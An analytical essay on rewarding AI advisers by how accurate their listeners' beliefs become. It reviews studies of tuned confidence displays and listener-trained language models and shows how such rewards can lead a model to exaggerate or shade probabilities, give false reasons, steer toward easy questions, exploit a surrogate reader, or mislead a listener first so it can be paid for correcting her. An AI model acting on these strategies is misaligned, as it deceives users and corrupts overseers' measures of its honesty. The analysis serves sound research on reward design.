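Training on real outcomes settles some of these disagreements. If events of this type happen half the time in the training questions, the listener's initial estimate of 0.2 is a mistake, and the AI gets more reward by correcting it. If they happen a fifth of the time, a well-trained AI's estimate is 0.43, and reporting the evidence honestly brings the listener to the same number.

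The harm arises when the training questions differ from the world. Developers sometimes balance a question set so that half the answers are yes. If the true rate is 0.2 and the listeners know it, the AI learns to present evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 as though it were 12, because this earns the best score on the balanced questions. In deployment, honestly presented evidence would move listeners to the correct probability of 0.43, but the AI moves them to 0.75, which gives them an excess Brier loss of 0.10.

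### Listeners who overreact or count evidence twice

A listener who overreacts gives the AI a reason to retreat towards the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 and the AI's estimate is 0.3, so the evidence ratio is 3.86. A listener who doubles the shift in log-odds squares that ratio and ends at 0.62. The AI does best by reporting 0.18, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.96, the square root of 3.86. The listener squares this smaller ratio and ends at 0.3.

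The honest report here produces an excess Brier loss of 0.10, while saying nothing would have left the listener at the base rate with an excess loss of only 0.04. Honesty can still be better than silence when the listener overreacts. If the same listener starts from a base rate of 0.5 and hears an honest 0.7, she ends at 0.84, with an excess loss of 0.02, half of what it would have been if she had heard nothing. The AI's best report in that case is 0.60. Azrieli and Das cite a more general result by Whitmeyer, that for any departure from Bayes' rule in the class they study, better information leads to a worse result in some decision. So even an adviser who shares the listener's goals may not want to reveal everything in a single message.

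Double counting overlapping sources can produce the same 0.62. Suppose the listener and the AI have read the same news article, which moved her from 0.1 to 0.3. If the AI then says 0.3, she counts the article again and moves to 0.62. The AI's best report is the base rate, 0.1, which leaves her at 0.3. To an outside observer, this AI looks like one that knows only the base rate.

De Clippel and Zhang show that treating K copies of one signal as independent is the same as multiplying the shift in log-odds by K, which is why both listeners reach 0.62. The best reports differ because the AI controls only one of the two copies, its own report, and cannot undo the effect of the article. If the listener had read the story in two outlets and counted it twice, she would already be at 0.62, and the AI's best report would be 0.03, a strong argument against an event that its own evidence makes more likely.

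Listeners can also make the opposite mistake, averaging two probabilities when the evidence behind them is independent and should be combined. Suppose the base rate is 0.5, the AI's estimate is 0.7, and the listener has independent evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Her evidence alone would put her at 0.7 or 0.3. If she combined it correctly with an honest report, she would reach 0.84 or 0.5. If she averages instead, she reaches 0.7 or 0.5. An AI that does not know which way her evidence points does best by exaggerating to 0.87, which leaves her at 0.78 or 0.58 and cuts the expected excess loss from 0.012 to 0.005. The direction in which the AI distorts can therefore depend on whether two people share their evidence or hold separate evidence.

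### Audiences with mixed reactions

An AI usually cannot tell exactly how a listener will respond. Suppose everyone starts at q, but the weight w varies from person to person and does not depend on the report. The average excess Brier loss is

E[(w(r − q) − (p − q))²],

where E is the average over listeners. Expanding the square and minimising over r gives

r − q = (p − q) × E[w]/E[w²].

The AI exaggerates if this ratio is above 1 and shades its report towards the base rate if it is below 1. When a sender is unsure of the receiver's updating rule, De Clippel and Zhang average payoffs over the possible rules, and they note that this resembles addressing several receivers at once. The formula likewise covers both a mixed crowd and a single listener of unknown type. In the table, the base rate is 0.5 and the weights in each row are equally common.

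| Weights in the audience | E[w]/E[w²] | Honest report | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.47 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The AI exaggerates less to an audience split evenly between weights of 0.8 and 0.2 than to one that always moves halfway, although the average weight is the same. When the estimate is 0.6 and the report is 0.65, the trusting listener overshoots to 0.62, while the sceptical one reaches only 0.53. The AI accepts some overshoot in one listener to reduce the shortfall in the other. This can leave a listener who adopts reports fully worse off. If half the audience has a weight of 1 and the other half 0.2, the AI reports an estimate of 0.9 as 0.96, and the first half adopts that figure.

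In the audience with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, an honest report of 0.8 leaves members at 0.65 and 0.95, so their average belief is exactly 0.8. Honesty is still not optimal, because reporting 0.74 leaves them at 0.62 and 0.86 and lowers the average excess loss from 0.0225 to 0.018. Stronger reports also spread the audience further apart, which the average belief doesn't show, so a designer needs to measure how much individual responses vary. Shading in this model requires some people to overreact, because when every weight is between 0 and 1, w² is never more than w and the ratio cannot fall below 1.

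Honesty is optimal when each person either adopts the report completely or ignores it. Each weight w is then 1 or 0, so w² equals w and the ratio is 1, even if only one person in ten adopts the report. This holds for any strictly proper score, because the report doesn't affect the scores of people who ignore it. But the chance that a person adopts the report must not depend on the number reported. Suppose that chance equals the report itself for reports above 0.5, so people are more likely to adopt bolder reports. An AI whose estimate is 0.7 then does best by reporting 0.73.

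A sender who doesn't know the receiver's starting probability, and prepares for the worst case, makes a similar compromise. Kosterina shows in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* that this sender hedges by inducing the action it wants in more states of the world but with a lower probability.

An AI that deals with the same person repeatedly may not have to compromise for long. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a sender, such as an AI assistant, that watches what a listener does to learn the fixed weight she gives its evidence. In one case, the listener's belief starts at 0.25, she acts once it reaches 0.6, and her weight is 0.7, so the sender needs evidence that supports a belief of 0.75. If the sender assumes a weight of 0.8, it uses evidence that supports only 0.69, and she doesn't act because her belief only reaches 0.56. If it assumes 0.6,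 it uses evidence that supports 0.83 and she acts, but the sender can produce evidence that strong only 30% of the time instead of 33%. The paper's algorithm therefore starts by assuming a very low weight and raises its estimate in small steps.

The sender in that model wants a particular action, which is why it loses so much when its evidence is too weak. But under a Brier reward, the AI loses more by assuming too little trust than by assuming too much. Suppose a listener starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to whatever the AI says, and the AI's own estimate is 0.7. If the AI assumes the listener gives its report a weight of 0.4, it says 1, and the excess loss is 0.0025. If it assumes a weight of 0.6, it says 0.83, and the excess loss is 0.0011. An AI that remembers its users could learn to tell different people different probabilities for the same event.

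### When the Brier and log scores lead to different reports

The choice of score matters only when no report can bring the listener's forecast to exactly p, or when one report has to serve several kinds of listener.

Suppose the listener becomes certain when the AI reports 0.9 or more and otherwise stays at 0.5. If the AI's estimate is 0.8, an honest report leaves her at 0.5, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A report of 0.9 makes her certain and lowers the expected loss to 0.20. Under the Brier score, the AI does better by making her certain whenever its estimate is above 0.75. Under the log score, it does better only if it is itself certain, because any chance of being wrong makes the expected loss infinite.

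The two scores can distort the AI's reports to the same listener in opposite directions. If the AI's estimate is 0.8, it overstates under the Brier score but can report honestly under the log score without lowering its expected reward. If its estimate is 0.95, honesty is optimal under the Brier score, but under the log score the AI has to report less than 0.9 to keep the listener from becoming certain.

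The difference shrinks quickly as the higher belief moves away from 1. For a listener who can reach only two beliefs, the table shows how high the estimate must be before the AI prefers the higher one.

| Reachable beliefs | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 and 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | never |

In mixed audiences, the log score usually gives more weight to the people closest to a confident mistake. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, an AI whose estimate is 0.8 does best by reporting 0.74 under the Brier score and 0.72 under the log score. The gap can be much larger when listeners start from different probabilities. Suppose the AI starts at 0.5 and has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises its estimate to 0.75. Half the audience starts at 0.2 and half at 0.8, so presenting the evidence honestly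 moves them to 0.43 and 0.92. Under the Brier score, the AI does best by presenting the ratio as about 10.5, which moves the two groups to 0.72 and 0.98. The second group was already so confident that pushing it further adds little Brier loss. The log score penalizes that extra confidence more, so the best ratio to present is about 4.9.

Neither score keeps the AI from stating certainty if the listener discounts what she hears. The halfway listener ends at 0.75 after hearing 1, so an AI whose estimate is 0.75 does best by saying 1 under both scores. Her log loss is then moderate even if the event does not happen. The log score penalises extreme final beliefs, so a designer worried about extreme reports has to check the reports separately.

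### What professional forecasters do under similar incentives

Human forecasters also earn rewards that depend on what an audience concludes from their forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyse two such rewards and find that one leads forecasters to shade their forecasts toward the base rate and the other leads them to exaggerate, even though they have the same information.

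In the reputation model, a forecaster wants to look well informed. Suppose everyone initially expects growth of 2%, and she receives a private signal of 4% that is as precise as the public information. Her honest forecast is 3%. If the audience assumes she is honest, it infers from this forecast that her signal was 4%, and later compares that signal with actual growth. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would look better informed if the audience thought her signal had been 3%. She therefore forecasts 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with a signal of 3% would.

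A contest instead rewards exaggeration. When the most accurate of many forecasters wins a single prize, split equally in a tie, a correct forecast earns more if few others made it. Honest forecasts cluster around the public expectation, so each forecaster gains by moving away from it. In equilibrium, the forecaster with the 4% signal reports 3.24%.

| Reward | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Reputation, if the audience expects honesty | 2.50% |
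| Size of the forecaster's own error | 3.00% |
| Winner-take-all contest | 3.24% |

The shading does not last once the audience expects it, but Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium of the reputation model reveals everything the forecaster knows. In one equilibrium, she can credibly say only whether her signal was above or below the public expectation. Detail is also lost with the halfway listener, but for a different reason: the AI gives the same report for every estimate above 0.75 because it cannot report a probability above 1. If the audience instead commits to judging the forecaster by the size of her own error, honesty is optimal again.

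Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the reputational and competitive incentives and find that they cancel at exactly one balance, which depends on the precision of the public and private information. If a designer added an opposing reward to cancel an AI's exaggeration, the right amount would likewise differ from one set of questions to another.

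Marinovic and colleagues also estimated the contest model on 1,318 forecasts of annual growth in US gross national product, which *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters put a weight of about 0.27 on their private information, compared with an estimated 0.13 for an honest forecaster. This fits the model, but they acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern, and that differences in the forecasters' starting beliefs could have inflated the estimate. The spread of forecasts was even wider in an anonymous survey, where forecasters had less reason to compete for attention. An exaggerated forecast is therefore not enough to tell whether the forecaster is overconfident or responding to a reward. To tell which is true of an AI, a developer needs a measure of the AI's estimate that does not depend on what it tells the listener.

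## What happened when AI advice was tuned to people's accuracy

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups tuned what computer systems show people to make those people's conclusions more accurate. Two of the systems learned to exaggerate. One displayed more confidence than its evidence supported, and the other made a spacecraft look more tilted than it was. Exaggeration would have helped much less with a third system, a language model that wrote paragraphs containing probabilities, because its readers mostly accepted those probabilities as stated.

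### How far people move towards AI advice

Researchers measure the weight on advice, w, by asking people for a forecast, showing them the advice and letting them revise. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the measured weight can be negative or greater than 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first forecast. For example, someone who revises a forecast from 0.68 to 0.75 after seeing advice of 0.70 has a weight of 3.5.

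The average weight people give the AI's report doesn't show on its own whether the AI has a reason to exaggerate. As the previous section explained, an average of 0.5 gives the AI a reason to exaggerate if everyone moves halfway toward its report, but not if half the people adopt the report and the other half ignore it. The designer therefore needs to know how far people move among those who respond to the report.

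In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou collected 7,871 answers on four tasks and found that people often ignored advice. The share of answers that changed after people saw the advice ranged from 35% for detecting sarcasm to 56% for recognising cities. Unless some people shifted their answers beyond the advice, the average weight they gave it cannot have been higher than those shares.

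A more recent experiment shows that an average can mislead. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then restated how likely they thought it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the stated belief did not change. Across all reports, beliefs moved about half as far as Bayes' rule recommends (a slope of 0.494), but among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949.

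These beliefs concern the AI's reliability, so the slopes are not weights on advice. But if people responded to advice in the same way, the AI's best exaggeration factor would be about 1.05 (1/0.949) instead of the 2.02 that the overall average suggests. Biswas and colleagues caution that the higher slope describes only reports that moved, and that an unchanged report may reflect rounding or a change too small to bother recording.

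How likely people are to revise a belief also depends on the advice they hear. In the same data, people were more likely to revise a belief when the feedback was further from it. The model that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted to their participants also predicts that confident advice makes people reconsider more often. An AI can therefore gain by exaggerating, because more people revise their beliefs, even if everyone who does so adopts its report in full. On this evidence, we should expect the AI to exaggerate, but how much is hard to predict from an average weight.

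Evidence is mixed on whether people move further towards advice when it is right. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students advice from a GPT model on 2,828 multiple-choice questions. How much weight the students gave the advice did not depend significantly on whether it was correct, came with a written justification, or was labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people talked to a language model and rated the odds that its guess was right before and after the conversation. They moved towards the guess less when it was wrong, which suggests that a conversation can help people detect errors, but the study found no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone.

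Language models hardly influence some audiences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants' final donation decisions did not depend on whether they got advice from a language model, a human or no one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for language models' errors in the community forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Those forecasts tended to move in the same direction as the models' predictions (correlation 0.20), but the link disappeared once the analysis allowed for both moving towards the truth.

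The Metaculus community had good reason not to follow the models, since its mean Brier loss was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model in the comparison. According to the study, less skilled users may behave differently, and the platform's median forecast would not reveal a minority who copied an AI. An AI rewarded for the accuracy of people who ignore it would learn very little.

### Tuning the confidence people see

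Vodrahalli and colleagues asked people to identify a painting's period, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit comment, and a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Participants placed a pointer on a slider to show which answer they favoured and how strongly. They then saw a marker showing the advice and could move the pointer.

The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, not the output of an AI model. Because it was an average, it was less confident on harder questions. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.074). Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time but never learned whether it was right on a particular question.

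The researchers used these answers to train two small neural networks. One predicted whether a person would change their answer, and the other predicted how large the change would be if they did. Together they formed a response function that also took account of the person's first answer, age, education and a few other characteristics. The second network explained 73% of the variation in the size of the change among people whose answers it had not been trained on.

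With that model of people fixed, the researchers searched for the display of confidence that would minimise the log loss of people's final answers. The display always recommended the same answer as the original advice. It could change only the strength of the recommendation in log-odds, by multiplying it by α and adding β. If α and β were both 1, advice of 0.6 would appear as 0.80. This is a very simple listener-score reward in which only the stated confidence can vary.

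The best display was overconfident. The fitted β was large, so even advice barely above 0.5 appeared fairly confident. Vodrahalli and colleagues think this is because advice helps people little until it is confident enough to make them reconsider. Their explanation fits the listener in the previous section who ignores anything that sounds uncertain.

For each of the four tasks, 50 new participants in the United States saw either the original or the tuned advice, chosen at random. The tuned advice improved accuracy and confidence in the correct answer on nearly all the tasks. It also raised the share of answers that people changed, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The improvements were larger for art and cities, where the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and census data, where it was right 78% of the time. The simulations had predicted this pattern, with accuracy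 rising 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate and 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate.

Another 50 people per task in the United Kingdom answered the art and cities questions, with the display tuned on American data. Tuned advice raised their final accuracy by 8.5 points on art and 1.7 on cities, or 5.2 points overall. With both countries combined, the effect of tuning was statistically significant for accuracy (p = 0.0089) and for confidence (p = 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹). The paper also reports p = 3.84 × 10⁻⁶ for the benefit of receiving any advice at all, rather than of tuning it.

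The accuracy result is more informative than the confidence result, despite its larger p-value. The confidence measure counts confidence in a wrong answer as negative, but it is not a proper score. Someone who is right 80% of the time can raise their expected score on it from 0.36 to 0.60 by reporting certainty instead of an honest 0.8, even though their expected Brier loss worsens from 0.16 to 0.20. The bonus also rose with this measure once a participant's average passed a threshold, which gave people a reason to overstate their confidence on the slider. Accuracy records only which answer people favoured, so neither measure shows directly whether their final probabilities improved.

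A follow-up on the art task with 100 more people suggests where the gain came from. Two of its displays removed all information about confidence by placing the marker the same distance from the midpoint for every question.

| Advice shown | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain, weighting all first answers equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
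| Tuned | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always 50% of the way to the end | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always 95% of the way to the end | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The last column adjusts for differences between the groups by averaging the gain over 21 ranges of first answer, weighting each range equally. On that measure, always showing the marker near the end of the scale worked as well as the tuned display. This suggests that people gained mainly by following the advice more often, and that knowing when it was more or less certain added little to their accuracy. The groups are small, so the exact ranking is not reliable.

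Following the advice more often helps when the advice is more accurate than the people who receive it. On the art task, someone who copied every recommendation would have been right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the people who saw the tuned display. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that they did not test experts and that they treated each person's behaviour as fixed. A doctor who has information the AI lacks could become less accurate by deferring to it. People who used the display for longer and saw the outcomes could also learn to discount it.

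The paper states that "the AI can mislead the user" in these experiments and that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. The next section covers whether such distortion is acceptable when it helps.

Another option is to help the person who receives the advice. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that showing people an AI's confidence had mixed results in earlier studies, partly because people also rely on their confidence in themselves. People who got help calibrating that self-confidence rejected correct advice less often and performed better, but they accepted wrong advice no less often.

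### Changing what people see

*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) applied a similar idea to observations. Its assistant estimates the state of a situation, such as a vehicle's position, and predicts what the user would believe after seeing each observation it could show. It then shows the observation that would bring the user's belief closest to its own estimate.

The assistant measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the user's belief to its own, which is the excess loss under the log score. Its objective is close to a listener-score reward, but it compares the user's belief with the assistant's belief and never with the actual outcome. If the assistant is wrong, its objective does not reward it for correcting the mistake.

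Twelve people, 11 of them men, tried the assistant on four tasks.

| Task | What the assistant showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time | The most informative rows first | 74.2% of guesses correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order (p < 0.01) |
| Driving a simulated car with a delayed video feed | A prediction of the current image | Higher driving scores (p < 0.001) |
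| Finding a goal on a grid with an incomplete map | Landmarks that appeared on the user's map | Faster progress to the goal (p < 0.01) |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | An exaggerated tilt indicator | Less tilt during the descent (p < 0.05) |

The assistant gave a deliberately false reading only in the last task. In the digit and map tasks it selected from true observations, and in the driving task it replaced an outdated image with its best prediction of the current one. Rewarding an assistant for people's accurate beliefs can therefore improve what they know without misleading them, if it has useful true information to choose from.

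The spacecraft task most closely resembles the halfway listener case. Players tended to land at an unsafe angle, and the researchers suspected that players were underestimating the tilt. The assistant fitted a curve to each player's actions to estimate the tilt that player inferred from each indicator reading. It then displayed the reading that should lead the player to infer the true tilt, which amounts to solving g(r) = p for the report r. According to the fitted curves, players underestimated tilt by different amounts, so the assistant exaggerated by a different amount for each player.

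Each player completed ten landings without help and then ten with it, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues argue that practice was not a major factor, because performance improved sharply as soon as players began using the assistant.

It is harder to tell whether the players' beliefs became more accurate. The assistant inferred beliefs from actions by assuming that people act almost optimally given what they believe. It could not distinguish a player who sees the tilt correctly but fires the thrusters too late from one who underestimates the tilt. An exaggerated indicator might help the late player land more safely while giving her a less accurate idea of the tilt. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure real users' beliefs, and so do not know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement.

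Researchers could measure beliefs in simulated users. In one simulation, a user navigated a house with an assistant that named one nearby object at a time. The assistant named distinctive objects, such as gym equipment, rather than walls and ceilings. The user's average log probability for their true position rose from −1.70 to −0.72, which is equivalent to a typical probability rising from 18% to 49%. The share of trips that reached the goal rose from 73% to 100%. The assistant knew exactly how this user updated their beliefs, which no designer would know about a real person.

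### Training language models on a reader's response

Band and colleagues trained their language model in two steps. In the first, the base model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request, and another language model summarised them with confidence levels based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary would state those percentages as its confidence in each. They completed this step by training Llama 2 7B to write such summaries directly, so its stated confidence began as an estimate of how consistently the model made a claim.

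The second step was reinforcement learning on trivia questions. The model wrote a paragraph, a reader made a forecast from it, and the model's reward was the log score of that forecast. Using people or a large language model as the reader would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to stand in for the reader. One extracted possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability.

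The surrogate's probabilities did not have to add up to 1, which created a loophole. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.7 and another has 0.3. The correct forecast has an expected log loss of 0.61, but a paragraph that led the surrogate to give both answers a probability of 1 would have an expected loss of zero. Band and colleagues closed the loophole by subtracting a penalty proportional to the difference between the total probability and 1. They prove that the reward is again strictly proper for the reader's forecast if the penalty's coefficient exceeds 1.

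They also penalised the model for drifting from how it behaved after the first step, so that it would not learn to exploit the surrogate's mistakes. Turtel and colleagues left out such a penalty when they scored a model's own forecasts. But when the reward is the listener's score, the penalty could help keep reports honest if the model starts out stating its confidence honestly, because it would pull the model back towards that usage whenever exaggeration earned a higher score.

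The second step improved the accuracy and calibration of readers' forecasts compared with the first step alone. Results from human readers closely matched those from simulated ones. With simulated readers, the improvement over models trained for factual accuracy also held on Jeopardy, science and biomedical questions not used in training. The small model was about as well calibrated as versions of GPT-4, although it got far more facts wrong.

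Band and colleagues reported calibration error instead of the log score that the model was trained on, because readers sometimes gave the correct answer a probability of zero, which would have made the average log loss infinite. A known weakness of calibration error is that a model can score perfectly by always stating its average accuracy, which doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. They checked for this and found that the model used a wide range of confidence levels, each close to the observed accuracy.

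The researchers noticed a different problem when the models wrote biographies of 500 people. After the first step alone, the model made a higher proportion of correct claims than one trained with reinforcement learning for factual accuracy. They attribute this to its claims being less precise and so easier to get right. In one example, the fully trained model's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne expressed uncertainty about where he was born, but called it "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula 1. The vagueness was already present before the second step, so the listener-score reward does not seem to have caused it. On the trivia questions, the reward should discourage vagueness, because a reader cannot give the correct answer much probability if the paragraph never mentions it.

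In theory, the model had little incentive to exaggerate in this experiment. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and the surrogate mostly had to extract the probabilities stated in the paragraph, so the response function was close to b = r. The experiment shows that training a model on a listener's score can get it to state useful confidence levels in prose, but it did not test how the model behaves when readers discount what it writes.

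*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) based its reward on a simpler reaction, whether a simulated listener accepted or rejected each answer given how confident it sounded. The training treated accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good. Rejecting a correct answer was worse, and accepting a wrong one was worst. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions and trained models to prefer the better ones. They told the listener to ignore its own knowledge, and removed the answer from the text when the listener had trouble doing so.

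In one test, five human annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original version of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and 17 from the trained version. They accepted almost the same number of correct answers, 31 and 30. The trained model also abstained more often. On 1,000 test questions, the share with no usable answer rose from 0.8% to 25%. The human test was small, but it suggests that the model had learned to signal doubt in ways that people, and not only its simulated listener, could recognise.

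This reward is not a proper score, because the confidence a model expresses affects it only by changing whether the listener accepts the answer. Suppose accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one is worth 1, rejecting a correct answer is worth 0.5, and accepting a wrong one is worth 0. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is p when the listener accepts and 1 − 0.5p when she rejects, so acceptance earns more whenever p is above 2/3. The reward then gives the model no reason to sound less sure at 0.7 than at 0.99, and the model may need to exaggerate at 0.7 to be accepted. The actual training specified only the order of the results, so it does not imply an exact threshold. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did find that the trained model hedged more when it was wrong and sometimes sounded more authoritative when it was right. For example, it added "Duh" after correctly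 giving the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with 100% confidence.

### What newer studies add

The experiments above used averaged human answers, video games and older language models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 help explain which parts of those results might apply to current systems.

The tuned display gave people a single number, and Band's readers saw a finished paragraph, but chatbot users can ask questions and challenge the answer. In *Confirmation bias*, some people probed the model in different ways, got conflicting information, became less confident in its guess and reached the correct answer. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* argues that developers need to study advice in live interactions because a model's attitudes in isolation may not carry over to conversations. Both papers give reason to doubt that a surrogate reader who cannot reply will predict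 what people do in a longer exchange.

A designer also needs to separate the effect of an answer from the effect of the confidence attached to it. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes a randomised experiment that can do this. Everyone first answered a question and stated their confidence. One group then revised without new information, another saw a language model's answer, and a third saw the answer with the model's stated confidence. Any difference between the last two groups comes from the model's stated confidence, which is what Vodrahalli and colleagues tuned.

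Some researchers now prompt a model to compensate for human error, without training it on people's scores. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a prompt that instructs the model to make an estimate, predict whether human forecasts are too high or too low, and adjust its forecast in the opposite direction. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.7 and it predicts a human forecast of 0.6. If someone will average the two forecasts, the model should report 0.8 to bring the average to 0.7. Anyone who reads only the model's forecast would see 0.8 and couldn't tell that its estimate was 0.7.

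## Checking what the listener's score does not see

An AI that estimates a probability of 0.7 can report 0.8 and still leave a listener at exactly 0.7, with the best possible expected score. Her score depends only on the probability she states and the outcome of one question. It would be the same if she believed 0.7 for a false reason, if the AI had picked an easy question, or if she privately believed something other than what she stated. In training, the listener may also be a language model that responds differently from a person. A designer has to check for each of these problems separately.

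### False reasons for true conclusions

Two arguments that leave the listener with a probability of 0.7 earn the AI the same reward, even if only one of them is true. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their mechanism for paying experts to explain their forecasts. Under their Theorem 8, the incentive to report probabilities truthfully is strict, because an expert who misstates his probability expects to earn less. The incentive to give truthful reasons is only weak, because an expert can't gain by inventing an explanation but may not lose by it either.

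In their model, an explanation divides the expert's evidence into a part that earlier experts have already revealed and a part that is new. The two parts, measured in log-odds, must add up to the probability he states. If they do not, the supervisor ignores his report, just as she ignores one with no explanation. But if he states his honest probability with a false explanation that adds up to it, she reaches the same probability as she would with a true one, and he earns the same amount for the same effort.

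The false explanation can still mislead the next expert. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, and the first expert has read a survey that supports 0.7. He reports 0.7 but attributes it to an interview that never took place. The second expert has read only the same survey, so he should also report 0.7. Instead, he treats the interview as independent evidence, combines it with the survey and reports 0.84. The supervisor adopts that number. The first expert loses nothing, because his payment depends only on the supervisor's earlier move from 0.5 to 0.7.

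Srinivasan and colleagues propose also rewarding each expert for the supervisor's later scores. In the example, the supervisor's expected log score is −0.611 at 0.7 and −0.677 at 0.84, so the invented interview lowers the first expert's expected reward by 0.066 times the weight the designer puts on later scores. They argue that this makes honest explanations strictly best, because only a true explanation lets later experts combine the evidence efficiently.

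The remedy requires a later expert who relies on the explanation. When an AI advises one person, who then waits for the outcome, there is no later expert. If later experts exist but give true explanations too little weight, the first expert again gains by exaggerating, this time in the reasons he gives.

The remedy also does not protect beliefs about other questions. Suppose a commuter asks whether tomorrow's train will be late. The AI's estimate is 0.7, because of engineering work that finishes tomorrow night. The commuter tends to dismiss engineering notices and would settle on 0.6 if the AI mentioned the work. Strikes worry her more, so the AI tells her that the drivers will probably walk out, and she settles on 0.7. The AI earns the full reward. But she now puts the probability of a strike at 0.6, while the AI's estimate is 0.05, and she may hire a car for the whole week. No one measures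 her excess Brier loss on the strike, which is 0.30.

Developers already use rewards with this gap. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* bases a model's reward partly on the probability a second model gives the correct image after reading the first model's reasoning with the final answer removed. There is a good reason for this, since the first model's accuracy fell sharply when the two models' probabilities diverged, which makes disagreement a useful sign of faulty reasoning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a false description of an image can also support the right answer.

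### Steering towards easy questions

An AI that influences what people discuss can improve their scores without teaching them anything, by steering them toward more predictable events. If the listener adopts the AI's estimate p, her expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event with probability 0.5 and 0.0475 for one with probability 0.05.

Suppose the AI has time to discuss only one of two topics. On the first, p is 0.5 and the listener believes 0.3, so an accurate answer lowers her expected loss from 0.29 to 0.25. On the second, p is 0.05 and she already believes 0.05. The AI's expected reward is about 0.20 higher if it discusses the second topic, where she has nothing to learn. The log score gives the same incentive, since her expected loss after the discussion would be 0.69 on the first topic and 0.20 on the second.

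The AI may not need to change the subject to get an easier question. If it can influence the wording of the scored question, it can replace "Will prices rise by more than 3%?" with "Will prices rise by more than 10%?", which is usually easier to predict. It can also raise its average score by declining to discuss uncertain matters, if the developer leaves those out of the average.

Paying for improvement removes the advantage of easy questions. If the listener starts at b₀ and ends at b, the expected improvement in her Brier score is

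(b₀ − p)² − (b − p)².

The unavoidable loss p(1 − p) cancels out, so the AI earns 0.04 on the first topic and nothing on the second. This works only if b₀ is the listener's own starting belief. If the developer assumed that everyone starts at 0.5, the AI would earn nothing on the first topic and 0.20 on the second, the opposite of what the reward is meant to do.

Under this reward, the AI gains most from questions on which people are badly wrong. That is often useful, but the score does not depend on how much a question matters. Correcting a trivial belief from 0.9 to 0.1 earns 0.64. Moving a patient's probability that a treatment will work from 0.5 to 0.7 earns only 0.04, although it could change her decision. A developer who wants the AI to focus on important questions has to choose them in advance or give them more weight.

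### Creating an error in order to correct it

A reward for improvement needs a baseline, and the AI may be able to lower it. Suppose the AI and the listener both start with an estimate of 0.7. The AI first gives a misleading argument that lowers the listener's estimate to 0.4. The developer records 0.4 as her starting belief, and the AI then corrects the error. Her expected loss falls from 0.30 to 0.21, so the AI earns 0.09 for returning her to where she began, whereas an honest AI would have earned nothing.

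The developer can remove this gain by recording the listener's belief before the AI says anything and scoring every step of the conversation from that point. The table compares three ways of scoring the same detour.

| What the developer pays for | When her belief falls to 0.4 | When it returns to 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on a baseline taken after the first message | Not scored | +0.09 | +0.09 |
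| Improvement on the previous step, at every step | −0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Improvement on the belief she held before the conversation, at every step | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |

With a fixed baseline, the AI's reward at each step is (b₀ − p)² minus the listener's excess loss at that step. The AI can't change the first term, so it maximizes its reward at each step by bringing her probability to p. It gains from misleading her first only if that makes her easier to inform later. This is true even if some steps have more weight than others. But if the developer compares each step with the one before, unequal weights can make the AI gain from misleading her first even when that doesn't make her easier to inform.

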